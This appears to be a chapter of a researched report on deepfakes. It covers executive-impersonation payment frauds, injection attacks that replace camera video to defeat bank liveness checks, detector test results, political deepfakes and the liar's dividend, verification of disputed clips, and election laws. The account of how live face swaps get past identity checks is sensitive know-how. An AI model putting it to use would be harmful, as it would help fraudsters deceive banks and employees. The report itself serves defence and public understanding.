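The call may not have contained a face swap. Chan said the fraudsters had found video and audio of the executives on YouTube and used deepfake technology to emulate their voices. They could have altered real footage of the executives to match their lips to a new script, a technique called reenactment. With either technique, if the video was recorded in advance, the executives on screen couldn't have answered an unexpected question.

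The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) announced charges against three men over a more interactive fraud that allegedly took $129 million from companies. In the press release, "super intelligence" means AI. The charges are unproven, and the men are awaiting extradition from Spain and the UK.

According to Brinsa's commentary on the indictment, *Deepfakes Don’t Wire Money* (2026), the targets were usually accounting staff who could approve large payments. After sending an email in the chief executive's name, the group tried to get the employee onto a phone or video call, where it used AI to imitate the chief executive's voice and sometimes image. The impersonator then sent the employee to a fake lawyer, who eventually gave the account details. The group generally used the names of real lawyers at large firms,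 so an employee who searched for the name would find a real person.

One defendant allegedly kept a handwritten script for the lawyer's calls. It included legal reasons for secrecy and a reply, if anyone asked, that other colleagues did not yet know about the deal. Few employees would know what an outside lawyer looked or sounded like, so an actor could have played the part without any software.

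### A false partner or employer

In October 2024, Hong Kong police broke up a group that had taken more than $46 million. The scam began with a text from a stranger who claimed to have added the wrong number (Stone, 2026, *Deepfake Crypto Scams*). Victims later saw her on video calls, with an AI-generated face, and put money into a fake cryptocurrency platform.

A conversation on video needs live software, so this case is probably closer to a true live swap than Arup's. Nobody had met the woman, so her face didn't have to resemble a real person's. It only had to stay the same from one call to the next and look convincing through a few minutes of talking. A detector that compares the caller with genuine footage of a named person can't help, because the victim has no such footage.

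A fake employer can also exploit the fact that a job applicant has never met the interviewer and expects to hand over identity documents and bank details.

### A false applicant

At the briefing on the Arup case, Hong Kong police also described fraudsters who had used eight lost identity cards to apply for 90 loans and register 54 bank accounts. The fraudsters used deepfakes of the people on the cards to trick facial recognition at least 20 times, CNN reported in February 2024. The police did not specify the technique, so the deepfakes may not all have been face swaps.

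The owners had reported all eight cards lost, so a lender could have rejected the applications by checking them against a current list of lost cards, without examining the face. The person impersonated in this kind of fraud takes no part in the call and may learn of the fraud only when a lender demands repayment.

### What the loss figures count

The largest loss reported for a single company in these cases, more than four times Arup's, involved a cloned voice but no faked face. In February 2026 the chairman of Fideuram, the private bank of Italy's Intesa Sanpaolo, received a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from Intesa's chief executive. A caller using a clone of a senior lawyer's voice then confirmed the request. The chairman told his finance department to make a series of transfers abroad, and the bank lost €95 million ($108 million), according to Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs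 Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026).

| Case | Reported loss | Reported imitation | Is a face swap confirmed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arup, 2024 | $25.6 million | Recorded video and voices | No, it could have been lip-sync |
| Hong Kong romance group, 2024 | Over $46 million | AI face on video calls | Likely, but the technique is unspecified |
| US indictment, 2026 | $129 million alleged | Voices, sometimes images | No |
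| Fideuram, 2026 | €95 million | Message and cloned voice | No false picture reported |

The reported sums are not fully accounted for. Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026) added up the six losses that the US prosecutors itemised and got about $31.9 million, a quarter of the alleged total. The rest may be real, but it is not yet public which companies lost it or whether those calls included video. Reuters' unnamed sources put Fideuram's recovered money at about €53 million and the missing money at €36 million, which leaves €6 million unexplained.

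Police totals cover far more than deepfakes. In 2025, people mentioned AI in 22,364 complaints to the FBI and reported losing almost $893 million, according to Stone. Investment fraud made up more than $632 million of that, or about 70%. These complaints can involve cloned voices or fake celebrity advertisements as well as video calls. The totals leave out cases where the victim never noticed the AI, and may include some where the victim wrongly blamed AI.

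Hong Kong police recorded 20,613 frauds in the first half of 2026, with losses of HK$3.51 billion, according to *上半年罪案跌1.5%* (2026), from Hong Kong's Information Services Department. Both figures were slightly lower than a year earlier. The average loss was about HK$170,000, so the Arup fraud cost as much as nearly 1,200 average ones. Even if this type of fraud is rare, it can matter to any company that makes large payments.

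Phone scams that rely on plain deceit remain common. Yau (2026), in *Hong Kong police arrest 61 in crackdown on phone scams*, reports a police operation targeting 54 cases with losses of more than HK$31 million. Most were "guess who I am" scams, in which the caller lets the victim supply the name of a friend or relative. Police recorded 3,766 phone scams of all kinds from January to May.

None of these sources gives the share of frauds in which investigators confirmed a face swap. That share is probably tiny, though confirmed cases will undercount actual ones because victims seldom record their calls. Cloned voices may be more practical for fraud than face swaps. *Deepfake CAPTCHA* (2023) judged live voice cloning the greater threat because phoning someone is easier than setting up a video call, and Fideuram's loss fits that judgment.

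Criminals can buy some of the skills they lack. In 2024 the UN Office on Drugs and Crime reported that mentions of deepfakes had risen by more than 600% on the Telegram channels and underground markets it monitored in connection with South-East Asian fraud. Mentions include advertisements, gossip and offers that are themselves scams, so they don't measure sales. Fraudsters also need people who can move the money, and the US indictment describes such specialists. According to Bot Mutiny, the group used accounts in nine countries and converted the proceeds to cryptocurrency, and one of the accused boasted of laundering more than $400 million in three years.

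### How a remote identity check works

Someone opening a bank account on a phone typically photographs an identity card and then records a short video of their face. The bank's software checks the card, compares the face on it with the one in the video, and tests whether a real person is in front of the camera.

The comparison uses identity embeddings. If the software accepts a similarity of 0.5 or higher, it might accept the card's owner at 0.75 and reject a thief using his own face at 0.10. But a thief using a face swap looks like the owner and could pass too. Raising the threshold to 0.70 would turn away owners who have aged or grown a beard, and might still admit a good swap. The bank therefore also needs a liveness check, which tests the recording for something other than likeness.

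A passive liveness check analyses the video without asking the user to do anything, while an active one gives instructions, such as turning the head. Both originally had to deal with presentation attacks, in which someone holds a photograph, a screen or a mask up to the camera. The camera films a real object in such an attack, so the object's physical traces appear in the video. Paper is flat and has edges, a screen has a grid of pixels, and a mask reflects light differently from skin.

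In an injection attack, the attacker replaces the camera's signal with false video. No paper or screen was in front of a lens, so even software that is good at detecting their traces may find none. NHI Mgmt Group, which publishes analysis of identity security, says that presentation-attack detection rests on the assumption that the camera captured the event directly.

| | Presentation attack | Injection attack |
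|---|---|---|
| What reaches the software | Real camera footage of a false object | False footage in place of the camera's |
| Possible traces | Paper edges, screen patterns, unnatural reflections | Faults in the generated face, signs of tampering with the device or signal |
| Main defence | Analysis of the picture | Protection of the device and signal, as well as analysis of the picture |

To protect the device, the bank's app can ask the phone's secure hardware for a signed statement that the phone and the app are unmodified. It can also look for signs that the video comes from something other than the built-in camera. To protect the signal, the bank can send a fresh random number at the start of each session and have the device sign the number together with the video:

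signature = Sign(device key, hash(video, random number))

A video from an earlier session would carry that session's number and fail the check. The connection must also be encrypted, but encryption protects the video only after the device has accepted it. As with signed photographs, protection is stronger the closer to the sensor it begins.

No single signal is conclusive. An honest customer may have an old phone that can't produce the signed statement, and the bank can usually get less information about a device through a website than through an app. The bank can offer those customers another route, such as a branch visit or a check with staff, instead of lowering the standard for everyone.

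### Standards and independent tests

The US standards institute NIST sets requirements for identity checks at three levels of assurance in its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63-4, 2025), which include a volume on proving identity, SP 800-63A-4. According to iProov (2025), an organisation that reviews an applicant's pictures without a live session at the second level must detect presentation attacks and look for signs of AI-generated media. iProov sells identity checks and has an interest in making the rules sound demanding. NHI Mgmt Group also notes that the guidelines treat injection separately from presentation attacks.

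In Europe, the technical specification CEN/TS 18099, first published in 2024, describes types of injection attack and defence and how a laboratory should evaluate a product against them. The older international standard for liveness tests, ISO/IEC 30107-3, covers only presentation attacks, so a bank can't tell from a certificate for that standard how a product handles injected video. The bank should ask which version of the product the laboratory tested, on which devices, how recent the fakes were, and how many genuine people the product rejected.

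Even presentation attacks, the older problem, are hard to detect reliably. In an independent test in 2023, NIST tried 82 programs that look for them in ordinary pictures. Some caught two or three types of attack, but none caught every type.

The most useful recent test of live-swap detection comes from the Brno University of Technology. For *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026) recorded 108 sessions with six volunteers. Of these sessions, 36 were genuine. In the other 72, one of two live face-swap programs changed the volunteer's face, and the team injected the result in place of the camera signal. The complete system combined detectors with instructions to move and had not been trained on either program.

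It wrongly accepted two of the 72 attacks (2.8%) and rejected four genuine sessions (11.1%). With so few attacks tested, the true miss rate could be nearly 10%. The false rejections would be the bigger practical problem. At these rates, a bank with 10,000 applicants, 50 of them using swaps, would reject about 49 attackers and 1,100 honest customers. Only about 4% of the people rejected would be attackers, so the bank would have to offer a second check instead of treating every rejection as fraud.

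Commercial products are not necessarily better. Firc and colleagues cite earlier research in which injected video defeated liveness products already in use, including some whose sellers advertised an active test.

### Challenges on a live call

A live face swap can respond to a random instruction, unlike a video recorded in advance. When the caller turns his head, the false face turns too, so a system that checks only whether the head moved will accept it. *DF-Captcha* (2022) proposed giving callers tasks that strain the swapping software enough to cause visible errors, which the victim or a detector can then notice.

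The Brno sessions began with two seconds of holding still, followed by between five and nine actions in random order. One detector had an AUC of 0.878 on the still part and 0.988 when the team averaged its scores over all the actions. Some of that improvement may have come simply from watching for longer, because the comparison was between one short segment and several. The results for single types of action are more modest:

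| Request | AUC, program trained for particular people | AUC, program using reference photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Hold still | 0.847 | 0.910 |
| Change expression | 0.871 | 0.924 |
| Turn or lean the head | 0.927 | 0.943 |
| Cover part of the face | 0.882 | 0.840 |
| Combine two actions | 0.932 | 0.867 |

Covering the face, which is popular advice, made the detector perform worse against the second program than holding still did. That program used a mask to keep hands in front of the new face, which is a plausible explanation, but the team didn't repeat the test without the mask to confirm it. This was the only difference in the table clearly larger than chance variation, and it is tentative because the study had six volunteers and made eight comparisons. Turning the head looks like the best single request, but the study can't establish a ranking.

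Response time was a weaker clue. Genuine users typically completed an action in 3.1 seconds, compared with 4.0 and 3.6 seconds for people using the two swapping programs. Average time per session distinguished genuine from swapped sessions with an AUC of 0.732. The team excluded sessions that ran out of time, which may have distorted the difference. On an ordinary call, a poor connection could easily add a second.

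Another kind of challenge changes the light on the caller's face. In *Detection of Real-time DeepFakes in Video Conferencing*, Guo, Wang and Lyu (2022) display a distinct pattern on the caller's screen and look for its reflection in the caller's eyes. A network that redraws the eyes may not reproduce it. But a screen 30 centimetres wide and half a metre away produces a reflection only about 2.3 millimetres wide, or roughly five pixels if the face is 300 pixels across on the call. Compression, glasses or a bright window could hide it. The evidence for the method comes largely from simulations.

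*Shaking the Fake* describes a system that makes the caller's phone vibrate in a chosen pattern, which shakes the camera, and checks whether the face in the video shows the matching disturbance. Its developers reported in 2024 that it was more than 95.2% accurate and took less than five seconds. The method needs control over the caller's phone, so a calling app could use it, but an employee who receives a suspicious call could not.

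Newer models may weaken these tests. Firc and colleagues didn't include a video diffusion model such as StreamingSwap, whose developers report that it preserves hands and other objects in front of the face. Software that carries over the real lighting more faithfully might also carry over more of a light pattern. StreamingSwap's delay of 1.8 seconds could reveal it in a timing test, but that delay may not last.

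A failed challenge is a good reason to end a call, but passing one is weak evidence of identity. A fraudster who uses his own face to pose as a lawyer the victim has never met will pass every time. Junior staff may also find it hard to tell a chief executive to turn sideways, and a caller who fails can always blame the camera for it.

### A payment request by video call

Suppose the chief financial officer appears on a video call and asks an accounts clerk to send €2 million to a new supplier by four o'clock. The purchase is confidential. Her face, voice and office all look right. The clerk doesn't need to decide whether the face is real, because the company can treat every such call as a request and never as an authorisation:

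1. The clerk ends the call and rings the officer on a number that was in the company's directory before the request. A number from the invitation, or from the caller, might lead back to the fraudster.
2. The clerk confirms the receiving account with the supplier, again through contact details the company already had or found for itself.
3. A second approver who wasn't on the call examines the purchase, the supplier and the results of both checks. The payment system won't release the money without this person.

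A perfect face gives a fraudster control over what the clerk sees on the call. It gives him no control over the officer's usual phone, the supplier's switchboard or the second approver's account. The chance of a loss is roughly

chance that the clerk believes the call × chance that the calls back fail × chance that the second approver agrees

Suppose a perfect face-swap always fools the clerk, call-backs fail to stop one fraud in 20, perhaps because someone skips them, and the second approver wrongly agrees to one in 10 of those that remain. The fraud then succeeds once in 200 attempts (1 × 0.05 × 0.10). If the approver takes the clerk's word, it succeeds once in 20. The second approval is therefore worth having only if the second person examines the evidence independently.

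The US indictment contains a case of this kind. According to Brinsa, an employee at a New York investment bank believed the fake executives and authorised a payment of about $2.85 million, but the bank's back office stopped it, for reasons not given in the indictment. About a month later, a bank in Rhode Island lost $2.68 million to the same method. Two cases are too few to show how well a second check works, but the first shows that a company can keep its money even after fraudsters have convinced the person they called.

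A simple call-back rule would not have prevented Fideuram's loss. If the finance department had rung the chairman, he would have confirmed the transfers, because he really had ordered them. The chairman himself needed to ring Intesa's chief executive, the supposed source of the request. The second opinion he got came from the fraudsters, who used a clone of the lawyer's voice. A company should therefore require everyone, including the chairman, to confirm a request with the person it supposedly started with. It should also promise in writing that nobody will be punished for delaying a payment to check, even when the caller turns out to be the real boss.

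A call-back can still fail if a criminal has taken over the officer's phone number or an insider has changed the directory. Delaying the first payment to any new account gives the company time to notice either problem.

Families can use the same method by hanging up and ringing the relative's usual number. It works less well against an invented partner, whose number has always belonged to the fraudster. The victim has to check the investment instead, by looking up the platform with the financial regulator and telling a friend or the bank about it before sending money. A job applicant can ring the employer's published switchboard number and ask for the interviewer.

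Anyone who has already paid should contact their bank's fraud team and the police at once. Fideuram noticed irregularities quickly, alerted banks and authorities in several countries, and recovered more than half the money. The rest had passed through a chain of foreign accounts into cryptocurrency.

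## Political deception and false claims of fakery

Voters can rarely check whether a video of a candidate saying something outrageous is real. They depend on journalists, election officials and the candidate's own denial, but a candidate can also deny a genuine recording.

### Counts from 2024 to 2026

None of the main counts of political deepfakes shows how many were face swaps. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, covers every use of AI that WIRED magazine collected from elections around the world in 2024. It sorts the 78 items by intent instead of technique. Half of them, 39, weren't meant to deceive anyone. They include parody, openly translated speeches, wrong answers from chatbots, and a Californian candidate's use of a clone of his own voice to talk to voters when he had laryngitis.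 Another four were financial scams featuring fake politicians, which leaves 35 cases of political deception.

The best-known cases from 2024 used techniques other than face-swapping. A cloned voice of President Biden told people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. Donald Trump shared AI-generated pictures of Taylor Swift's fans wearing T-shirts that supported him. In Indonesia, the campaign of Prabowo Subianto, a former general, used cartoon avatars to make him look likable.

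Another list, from the German Marshall Fund, has 133 entries, although it starts in September 2023. Both totals are small for a year with so many elections, but they include only what somebody noticed and reported. They can also include mistakes, since one "AI" video in WIRED's collection turned out to feature a hired actor. *Deepfakes* is a loose label in such lists. *Merging AI Incidents Research with Political Misinformation Research* (2024), which introduced a database of political deepfakes, mentions some made to criticise politicians and others used in campaign advertisements.

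No comparable count seems to exist for the 2025 elections. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) helps explain why many political fakes are easy to recognise. It found that influencers, political consultants and other creators often make their use of AI obvious, or use it to promote a candidate, because hidden deception could bring legal trouble and damage their reputations.

The best figures for the US midterms of November 2026 cover paid advertising. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertisements, first counted 33 AI-made or AI-enhanced ads, in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, published in May. Its later counts appear in its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) and in Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026).

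| Count | Ads | Spending | Ads without an AI label | Ads from Republican or conservative sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 33 | About $20 million | 52% | 70% |
| 4 September | 164 | Just under $80 million | 69% | 80% |
| To 11 October | 220 | Over $137 million | Over 70% | 81% |

The same group had found less than $50,000 of spending on AI ads in the 2024 campaigns. After the midterms, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) gave a higher total and put the Republican share of ads at 90%. That share is hard to reconcile with the October count, because reaching it would have taken about 200 more ads in three weeks, all Republican. The 90% figure may be the share of spending, which had already reached 88%, or come from a different count.

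These totals count ads in which AI made a candidate's face, but also ads in which it supplied a stock shot of a handshake, so they don't measure deepfakes. An ad by Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas, is clearly one of the more serious cases. It showed an AI-generated version of his opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and giving a speech about God and gender that he never gave. Even in this case, it is unclear from the term "AI-generated" whether the makers swapped a face or generated the whole scene.

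The true share of unlabelled ads is probably higher. The Wesleyan team finds ads partly by searching for AI labels, so it is more likely to miss unlabelled ones, especially if the use of AI is subtle.

### Reasons to expect serious harm

A fake released just before a vote may mislead voters before anyone can check it. Tracing a faked recording can take days, and the faked audio clip of Michal Šimečka appeared two days before Slovakia's election. The magician who made the Biden recording said it took him 20 minutes and cost $1, according to PolitiFact, a US fact-checking outlet.

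The Biden call also reached voters by phone, where journalists and researchers couldn't see it spread. They have the same problem with private messaging groups. Lists built from news reports and public advertisements will miss much of what circulates there, so a low count is little evidence of whether deepfakes are rare or common in private channels.

Sexual deepfakes can drive women out of politics even if no voter is deceived. Many people depicted in them withdraw from online life, and a candidate who does so loses a main way of reaching voters. No one knows how many women have resigned or decided not to stand because of these images.

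Fakes may also make voters doubt everything. Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that voters are tempted to say "I don't know what to believe anymore" and then believe nothing. He added that candidates may have to spend their time rebutting fakes instead of explaining their policies. Ernesto Calvo, a political scientist at the University of Maryland, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that AI-made videos will eventually make voters care less about factual accuracy. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes survey data in which one of election officials' main concerns was that AI-generated material might undermine trust in elections.

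These informed predictions are plausible. But trust in American institutions was already falling, as Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) points out, so it would be hard to tell how much of any further fall deepfakes caused.

### Reasons to think the danger is overstated

People were faking political videos long before AI, and the old methods still work. A "cheap fake" is a recording that someone has altered with ordinary editing or presented with a false date or caption. In 2024 an editor cut the word "not" from a speech by the Indian opposition leader Rahul Gandhi, so that he appeared to predict victory for his rival. Another editor slowed down a recording of Kamala Harris to make her sound drunk or unwell. The News Literacy Project found that cheap fakes about the 2024 US election were seven times as common as AI-generated ones, and in Bangladesh the ratio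 was more than 20 to 1, according to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute.

Kapoor and Narayanan also estimated that none of the 39 deceptive items would have cost more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI. For example, a voice impersonator could have recorded the Biden call. They argue that getting people to see and accept a fake is harder than making one, and that people mostly accept false stories that fit what they already think. A partisan may knowingly share a poor fake, and someone on the other side will reject even a good one.

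This argument fits the 2024 US election well. Two of the biggest false stories before the vote were that immigrants were eating pets and that the federal government was mishandling hurricane relief. Bruce Schneier of Harvard told PolitiFact that AI didn't drive the spread of either.

It fits the 2026 midterms less well. Campaigns have money for distribution, and spending to 11 October averaged about $620,000 per AI ad. An attack ad can also succeed without converting the other side, by making supporters angrier or discouraging a few undecided voters. In the same article, the political scientist Daniel Schiff said that deepfakes had seemed quite effective at stirring up hostility between parties in 2024.

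Javaid (2026) reports in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates of 2026, won his Senate race. His victory shows that a heavily deepfaked candidate can still win, but he might have won by more without the ads.

Small effects are extremely hard to prove. Suppose a fake persuades one viewer in 200 to switch candidates. If a million voters see it, 5,000 switch, which changes the gap between the two candidates by 10,000 votes. A researcher who wanted to detect that effect in an experiment would need roughly

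people in each group = 16 × 0.25 / 0.005² = 160,000

where 0.25 is the variance of a choice that splits voters evenly, 0.005 is the effect, and 16 is a standard multiplier that gives an 80% chance of detecting it. No experiment on deepfakes comes close to that size. The lack of proven effects is therefore good evidence against huge effects but weak evidence against ones that could decide a close race.

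### Whether fake video is more convincing than text

A video can make viewers believe that something happened, and it can change whom they support. Changing their support is harder, because a voter may believe a scandal and still vote for the politician.

In an experiment with 5,750 Americans, Barari, Lucas and Munger (2021) showed some participants a deepfake of a politician and gave others the same invented scandal as text or audio. Up to half of the participants found the video credible, but it was no more credible than the text or audio. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) cites other research suggesting that false video may be better than text at changing beliefs, and describes the question as unsettled. The Barari experiment predates today's video generators, so it can't show how convincing the newest fakes are.

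A propagandist may not bother with a face swap if text works about as well as video. In October 2026 OpenAI reported stopping an Iranian operation that had used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write almost 100 false news stories for outlets around the world. Some legitimate outlets published the articles, according to *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026).

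### The liar's dividend

Politicians can exploit public awareness of deepfakes by dismissing genuine recordings of themselves as fake. Any support this saves them is known as the liar's dividend. Politicians used this tactic before deepfakes were convincing. In 2017 Jim Fouts, an American mayor, called recordings of his offensive remarks "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed they were genuine. In Gabon, a video showed the president looking healthy, and a claim that it was a deepfake helped to set off a failed military coup.

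Schiff and colleagues measured the effect in five experiments with 15,287 American adults. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two from each party, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. The researchers chose politicians who were no longer in office or running for it, so that the experiment wouldn't influence an election.

Two of the experiments, in February 2021 and November 2022, compared text with video. Some participants watched the genuine footage and others read a transcript. They then saw either no response from the politician or a false claim that the story was fake. One version of the claim stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more, and the other blamed political opponents. Finally, participants rated how willing they were to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician. The table shows how much the claim raised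 their combined rating, in standard deviations, compared with no response.

| False claim | Text, 2021 | Text, 2022 | Video, 2021 | Video, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Nobody can tell what is true" | 0.19 | 0.24 | No clear gain | No clear gain |
| "My opponents are behind this" | 0.15 | 0.21 | No clear gain | 0.14 |

A gain of 0.2 would move a person from the middle of the group to above about 58% of it. In the 2021 experiment, 44% of those who read about the scandal and saw no response said they wouldn't support the politician. Among those who saw a false claim of fakery, 32% to 34% said this.

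A false claim of fakery also worked better than apologising or staying silent. It did at least as well as a plain denial, so part of the benefit probably comes from denying the story at all and has little to do with deepfakes. Participants' trust in the media generally didn't fall, and they didn't consistently stop believing the scandal. Some may have welcomed a reason to keep supporting the politician.

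The video results are reassuring, but the comparison with text was imperfect and the findings may be out of date. Politicians in the video groups said that someone had made a deepfake, while those in the text groups said that the story was false, and the deepfake accusation may be harder to believe. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% in 2021 to 8% by late 2022. The one clear gain from denying a video came in that later experiment, although it also took place just after an election, when party loyalty was probably stronger. Far more voters have now seen realistic AI-generated video of politicians, which may have made the excuse more believable, so the experiment is worth repeating.

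Schiff and colleagues also found that a fact-check can cancel the benefit a politician gains from falsely calling a real recording fake. A newsroom with evidence that a recording is genuine therefore has good reason to publish that evidence alongside the politician's denial.

### Checking a disputed clip

In May 2024, right-wing accounts in the UK widely shared a video of Rachael Maskell, the Labour MP for York Central, as if it were new. It appeared to show her telling a crowd that the country must "keep going" with mass migration. The video looked like a deepfake because her mouth didn't seem to match the words and the BBC logo appeared to move. Verdict reports that the speech was real but came from a 2015 Refugees Welcome rally in York.

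A newsroom that receives such a clip should check separately whether Maskell said these words, whether anyone has altered the recording, and whether she said them recently. Because cheap fakes are so common, it should check the date before looking for traces of AI.

A reporter would look for the earliest post and ask whoever published it where the video came from. The BBC logo is a useful lead because the BBC can search its archive. The reporter can also run a reverse image search on frames that show the stage, crowd or banners, and look for other recordings of the same event. A matching video uploaded in 2015 would show that the footage was shot that year or earlier.

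The reporter then has to compare the clip word by word with the longest version available. Finding the right rally isn't enough, because an editor may have removed a word, as in the Gandhi video. The reporter also has to explain the oddities, which can have ordinary causes. Sound often goes out of sync when someone converts a video, and a logo can shift if someone films a screen by hand or zooms in. The reporter should check whether the original has the same faults.

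A detector would have been little help here, because it could have correctly found no manipulation and still missed the false date. Pagon and colleagues also point out that detectors with high benchmark scores routinely fail on material from the internet. When the Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots in 2026, most couldn't identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves, according to Ahmed. A signed original from the broadcaster would be better evidence, but most footage from 2015 has no signature.

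Maskell's office should get a chance to respond before publication. The office can answer "Is this fake?" with a simple yes or no. Questions about where she was speaking, when, and who else was there are more useful because the reporter can check the answers.

Once the newsroom finds the original recording, its report can say: "This video shows Rachael Maskell at a rally in York in 2015. Posts that present it as recent are wrong." If the newsroom has to publish before then, it should state what it knows and what it doesn't: "We have not established when this speech took place. Ms Maskell's office says it was in 2015. We have not found the original recording." Calling the clip "possibly AI-generated" because it looks odd would have been a mistake here, and it would have given Maskell a false excuse if the speech had been recent.

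The newsroom can describe the clip without embedding it or linking to the post. If readers need to recognise it, a single still with "OLD FOOTAGE" printed across it is safer than a playable copy, which others can cut out and share again. The headline should give the true date instead of repeating the false claim. If hardly anyone has seen the clip, it may be better to finish the checks and hold the story, because a news report could give a fake its first large audience. In the last days of a campaign, that choice is harder, and a short notice that says what remains unknown, updated at the same web address, is usually better than silence.

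### Election deepfake laws

The United States has no federal law on the use of AI in elections, but more than 30 states had passed rules covering AI-generated political advertising by June 2026, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads*, a guide from the law firm Wiley. Most require a clear label that people can see or hear. Colorado and Washington also require one in the file's metadata. Other states ban some political deepfakes outright. Large platforms such as Facebook, Instagram and YouTube have their own disclosure rules for political ads.

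Texas bans political deepfakes in the 30 days before an election, and breaking the law is a misdemeanour. The short period limits how much speech the ban affects, but it also lets campaigns use deepfakes earlier. In 2026 the ban wouldn't apply until October. By late June, AI ads against Talarico from the group Citizens for Sanity had appeared on Facebook screens about 1.4 million times, including repeat showings to the same people, according to PolitiFact.

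Labelling laws can apply all year, but enforcement may come too late to help voters. Oregon's law is two years old, and its main test case involves Jonathan Lockwood, who posted many AI videos while running for Congress. OPB (2026) reported that in July 2026, after he had lost the May primary, state officials were still investigating whether he had broken the disclosure rule. A label may not remove a video's effect either. Ridout warns that false claims in an ad can influence even voters who know that AI made it.

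Courts have been wary of broad bans because American law gives political speech, including satire, especially strong protection. California's AB 2839 let people sue over deceptive, digitally altered election material and required labels on parodies. Christopher Kohls, who had used a cloned voice to parody a Kamala Harris campaign video, challenged it. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of the law, and in August 2025 he struck it down as a violation of free speech. He also struck down AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election material, because federal law generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The AB 2839 ruling shows that a law is vulnerable when it restricts satire along with deception, though these rulings don't bind courts in other states.

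Older laws can sometimes cover the same conduct. The Federal Communications Commission fined the political consultant behind the Biden call $6 million under its rules on automated calls, which apply whether or not a call uses AI. A New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges in June 2025. A narrow rule against impersonating a candidate to mislead people about voting should be easier to defend in court than a general ban on political deepfakes. It wouldn't cover an attack ad like Paxton's, for which a clear label is probably the most a state can safely require.

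## How ease of use changes the risk, and whether restricting tools helps

An easier tool can increase abuse enormously or hardly at all, depending on what was holding people back. A rough formula separates the possibilities:

expected harm = people willing × share of them able × attempts each × harm per attempt

In an invented example, 1,000 people would make a sexual fake of someone if they could. If 1% of them have the skill, 10 can make one. If an app lets 90% of them do it, 900 can. The number of images probably rises by much less than 90 times, because the original 10 are likely to be enthusiasts who make more images each. If each enthusiast makes 60 images and each of the 890 newcomers makes two, the total rises from 600 to 2,380, about four times as many.

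The factors also affect one another. An easy tool can increase the number of people willing to make a deepfake, because someone who would never spend a weekend learning a program may try an app out of curiosity. Newcomers may also depict different people. Enthusiasts on public forums often want celebrities, but a schoolboy with an app is more likely to pick a classmate, and everyone she knows may see the result, so the average harm per image could go up.

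Easier face-swapping software probably matters less to organised fraud groups than to a lone offender with a grudge. A group that expects to steal millions can pay someone who already has the skills, and it may need only a cloned voice.

### What beginners could do in 2023

In *Can deepfakes be created by novice users?*, Mehta, Jagatap and colleagues (2023) measured how many people could make a deepfake. They gave 39 participants two hours to make a video of a member of the research team saying a set sentence, using about three hours of footage of him and any tools they chose. All the participants were from a university and had taken at least one course in computing or visual effects, but only three had ever tried to make a deepfake. Nine (23.1%) produced a fake with both picture and voice, and 20 produced neither.

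In a second session, 29 of the same people received a voice-cloning tool, a lip-sync program and tutorials for both, and 17 (58.6%) succeeded. Some of the improvement may have come from practice. Ten people had also dropped out, but even if all ten would have failed, the success rate would have been 17 out of 39 (44%), nearly double the first result.

Five examiners, who knew that the videos might be fake, recognised all the finished ones as fake. But when they watched the second session's videos with the sound off, they found the pictures realistic. The voices only vaguely resembled the man's, and the lips were slightly out of sync with the sound, so a beginner's silent clip might have been more convincing.

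The experiment is only indirect evidence about face swaps, because participants had to make a man's own face speak. Of the 15 people who made a fake video in the first session, one used DeepFaceLab. The researchers also advised anyone stuck for more than ten minutes, so people working alone might have done worse. Participants had most difficulty finding a suitable tool and getting it to run. About half of the 28 requests for help in the first session were about debugging.

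### What has changed since

Apps and websites have largely removed both difficulties. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes nudifying apps that need only an uploaded photograph and return a result within minutes. It cites a 2026 investigation by the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, which found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress a woman in a picture or put her in minimal clothing. People had downloaded these apps more than 705 million times. This shows that beginners no longer have to search hard for a tool, but not how many people used the apps for abuse, since the apps may have other features.

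A common claim is that anyone can make a sexual deepfake with one photograph, in 25 minutes, at no cost. This is believable for one-shot swaps and nudifying apps, which need only one photograph, and an app takes less than 25 minutes. It is wrong for DeepFaceLab, which needs hours of training and far more pictures. Whether there is no cost depends on whether the person already owns a suitable computer or can get by on an app's free credits. The claim also leaves out failed attempts and whether the result would convince anyone. A lawmaker or journalist who repeats it should name the kind of software it describes.

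### Ready-made models of real people

Some people now share models they have made, which spares others the difficult part of the work. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found 34,439 models that their makers had tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site where people share image-generation models. These models had almost 15 million downloads since November 2022. Most were small add-on models for drawing one person. In a sample of 2,083 models of real people from Civitai and a similar site, Hugging Face, 96% depicted women.

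The "Celebrity" tag was often applied to people who were not very famous. One of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram. One account had posted 975 models, while about half of the 2,804 uploaders had posted only one. A site could remove many models by banning a few accounts, but it would still have to deal with more than a thousand occasional uploaders.

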